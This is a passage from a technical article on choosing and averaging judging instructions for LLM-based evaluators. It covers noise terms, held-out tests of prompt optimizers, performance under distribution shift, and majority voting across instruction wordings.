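$$\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{KM} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(p_n-\bar p)^2$$

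The first term is noise between calls, where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer and $\overline{p(1-p)}$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ over all instructions and items. In the second term, $p_n$ is the true average accuracy of instruction $n$ on these items, and $\bar p$ is the mean of $p_n$ over instructions.

Testing instructions on more items reduces the noise, but it can also shrink the real differences in their average accuracy. Suppose one instruction is right 90% of the time on the first item and 50% on the second, and another has the opposite pattern. They differ by 40 points on each item, but both average 70% across the two.

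Gao and colleagues found this pattern on competition mathematics. They trained a model to write better general instructions for a small Qwen model, using the Qwen model's accuracy as the reward. Training on all 30 problems from one year's competition raised accuracy on the next year's problems only from 47.0% to 47.2%. Training on two problems chosen because the instructions differed most on them raised it to 54.0%, and another such pair raised it to 50.1%. Training on one problem at a time gave 47.8% and 45.0%, so one problem was too few. GEPA also did not improve on 47.0% in this test.

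On IFBench, where a good instruction tends to help with many items, the full training set of 64 items worked best. It raised accuracy from 35.0% to 39.5%, while four selected items raised it only to 35.7%.

Searching for a better judging instruction and comparing the final candidates should be separate steps. Items on which instructions disagree can help the search find a better candidate, but they don't represent the benchmark. Two instructions with the same average accuracy over the full set of items are equally good by that measure, even if they differ greatly on two selected items.

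### Held-out tests on judges

Several studies have applied automatic search to judges and tested the results on new items. Wen and colleagues searched on half of each dataset and tested on the other half. Their method estimates how much each option, such as a ten-point scale, helps on average, and tries promising options more often. It also jumps to untried combinations that look good according to these estimates, which helps it escape local optima.

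Across five datasets, the search raised the average correlation between GPT-4o-mini's scores and human ratings from 0.43 to 0.54, and Qwen's from 0.39 to 0.51. The search started from a general MT-Bench instruction, which leaves more room for improvement than a carefully prepared one. A human-designed instruction with example ratings reached 0.47 with GPT-4o-mini, also with one call per item, so the search's gain over that instruction was 0.07 rather than 0.11.

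*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a much smaller test. The optimizer added examples from 20 labeled samples to the judge's instruction, and the judge's alignment with human scores on ten other samples rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Scores could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so this gain amounts to roughly one fewer half-point disagreement per criterion. The result is promising but too small to establish a general improvement.

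In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the items being judged change over time. Two judges, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4, rated conversations between shoppers and chatbots for bias, toxicity and personalization. After certain numbers of conversations, one of several optimizers revised the judging instruction using the human scores collected so far. The researchers then measured the judge's average error on later conversations, which the optimizer had not seen.

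The best optimizer depended on the judge. Only two of the 23 configurations were efficient for both judges, meaning that no other configuration had a lower error without costing more. In a second experiment, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high and low human scores partway through. For one type of change, the table shows how much the optimized instruction lowered the error compared with the starting instruction. A negative number means the optimized instruction did worse.

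| Judge and optimizer | Just before the change | Just after | At the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4-nano, GEPA | 53% | 1% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, rubric rewriting | 58% | −12% | 25% |
| Gemma 4, rubric rewriting | 59% | −11% | 39% |
| Gemma 4, SIMBA (adds rules and examples) | 59% | 31% | 51% |

The optimized instructions had probably become too specialized to the earlier mix of scores, though the experiment does not prove this. Later revisions recovered much of the advantage, but most configurations did not return to their earlier level. Each figure is a median of only three runs, and the optimizers received accurate human scores immediately, which few evaluators could provide. An instruction that was once the best may therefore need rechecking when the outputs being evaluated change.

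### Many instructions may be nearly as good

Evaluators may not need the best instruction, because a very good one is far easier to find. If they draw 59 instructions at random from the 9.8 million, there is a 95% chance that at least one is among the best 5%, but only about a 6 in a million chance that one is the very best. They still need enough labeled items to recognize a very good instruction.

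Zhu and colleagues argue that the space of prompts contains many good local optima, and their results support this. They compared three search methods, ranging from simple random rewriting to a team of agents that ran code to diagnose errors. On the financial formulas, the methods reached 85.5%, 85.5% and 86.5% accuracy, up from 67.5% without optimization. On the other two tasks, they finished within 1.8 points of one another and at least 5.5 points above the starting accuracy. Optimizing the prompt therefore mattered much more than which of the three methods was used. Another search method, GEPA, gained far less on all three tasks, so not every search finds one of these good optima.

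The finding that judges' accuracy rarely changes with design also suggests that many reasonable instructions are about equally accurate. If the true accuracies of 20 instructions have a standard deviation of only half a point, the best is less than one point better than the average. With an error correlation of 0.8, an evaluator would need about 1,500 labeled items to reduce the separate errors to half a point too. Labeling that many items is worthwhile only if such a small improvement would affect a decision.

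This argument applies only to the objective the evaluator measured. Two equally accurate instructions can differ in severity, as the longest and shortest did, or produce different verdicts on many items. The evaluator can then choose between them on other grounds, such as cost, how often repeated runs give the same verdict, or the balance of wrong passes and wrong fails.

### Averaging over several instructions

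Another option is to use several reasonable instructions and average their scores. Suppose a benchmark score is off by an error that all the instructions share, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{shared}}$, and by an error specific to each instruction, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{own}}$. Averaging over $V$ instructions leaves a typical error of

$$\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{shared}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}{V}}$$

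If the shared error is 2 points and the separate error is 4, the typical error is 4.5 points with one instruction, 2.7 with the average of five and 2.4 with the average of ten. Averaging more instructions can't bring it below 2, because it doesn't remove errors that all the wordings share, such as a bias toward long answers.

Averaging scores across instructions needs no human labels, unlike selecting the best instruction. It also doesn't favor an instruction that scored well by chance, provided that the evaluator chooses the instructions before seeing their scores. But it gives a broken instruction as much weight as a good one. If four instructions each produce a pass rate of 70%, and the judge reads a fifth instruction in reverse and passes 30%, the average is 62%. Evaluators should therefore test each instruction on a few clear cases and check the share of unreadable outputs before including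 it.

As in a multiverse analysis, the average also depends on which instructions the evaluator includes. In Yorke's eight versions of the Arena-Hard judge, GPT-4.1 mini's score averaged 49.6 when the judge returned only a label and 53.3 when it reasoned first. The average of all eight is about 51.5, which is not close to either group's average. Using six versions with reasoning and two without would raise it to about 52.4. If the evaluator has a good reason to prefer judges that reason first, it makes more sense to average over several wordings of that design than to mix both designs.

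For individual verdicts, the evaluator can take a majority vote over several instructions. Unlike voting over repeated calls with one instruction, this can reduce errors that one wording causes every time. Whether it does better than choosing the best instruction depends on the items where the instructions disagree. Suppose all instructions are right on 55% of items and wrong on 15%, and each is independently right two thirds of the time on the other 30%. The average instruction is then right on 75% of items, and a vote over five is right on 78.7%. This is a gain of 3.7 points, compared with 2.7 points for the selected instruction in the earlier example.

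Suppose 60% of items are always judged correctly, 10% are always judged wrongly, and each instruction is right on only half of the contested items that remain. The average accuracy is still 75%, but voting does not improve it. If most instructions are wrong on the contested items, voting lowers accuracy. An evaluator with labels can test whether different wordings add anything beyond repetition by comparing one call under each of five instructions with five calls under the selected instruction, on items not used in the selection. Both options use five calls per item.
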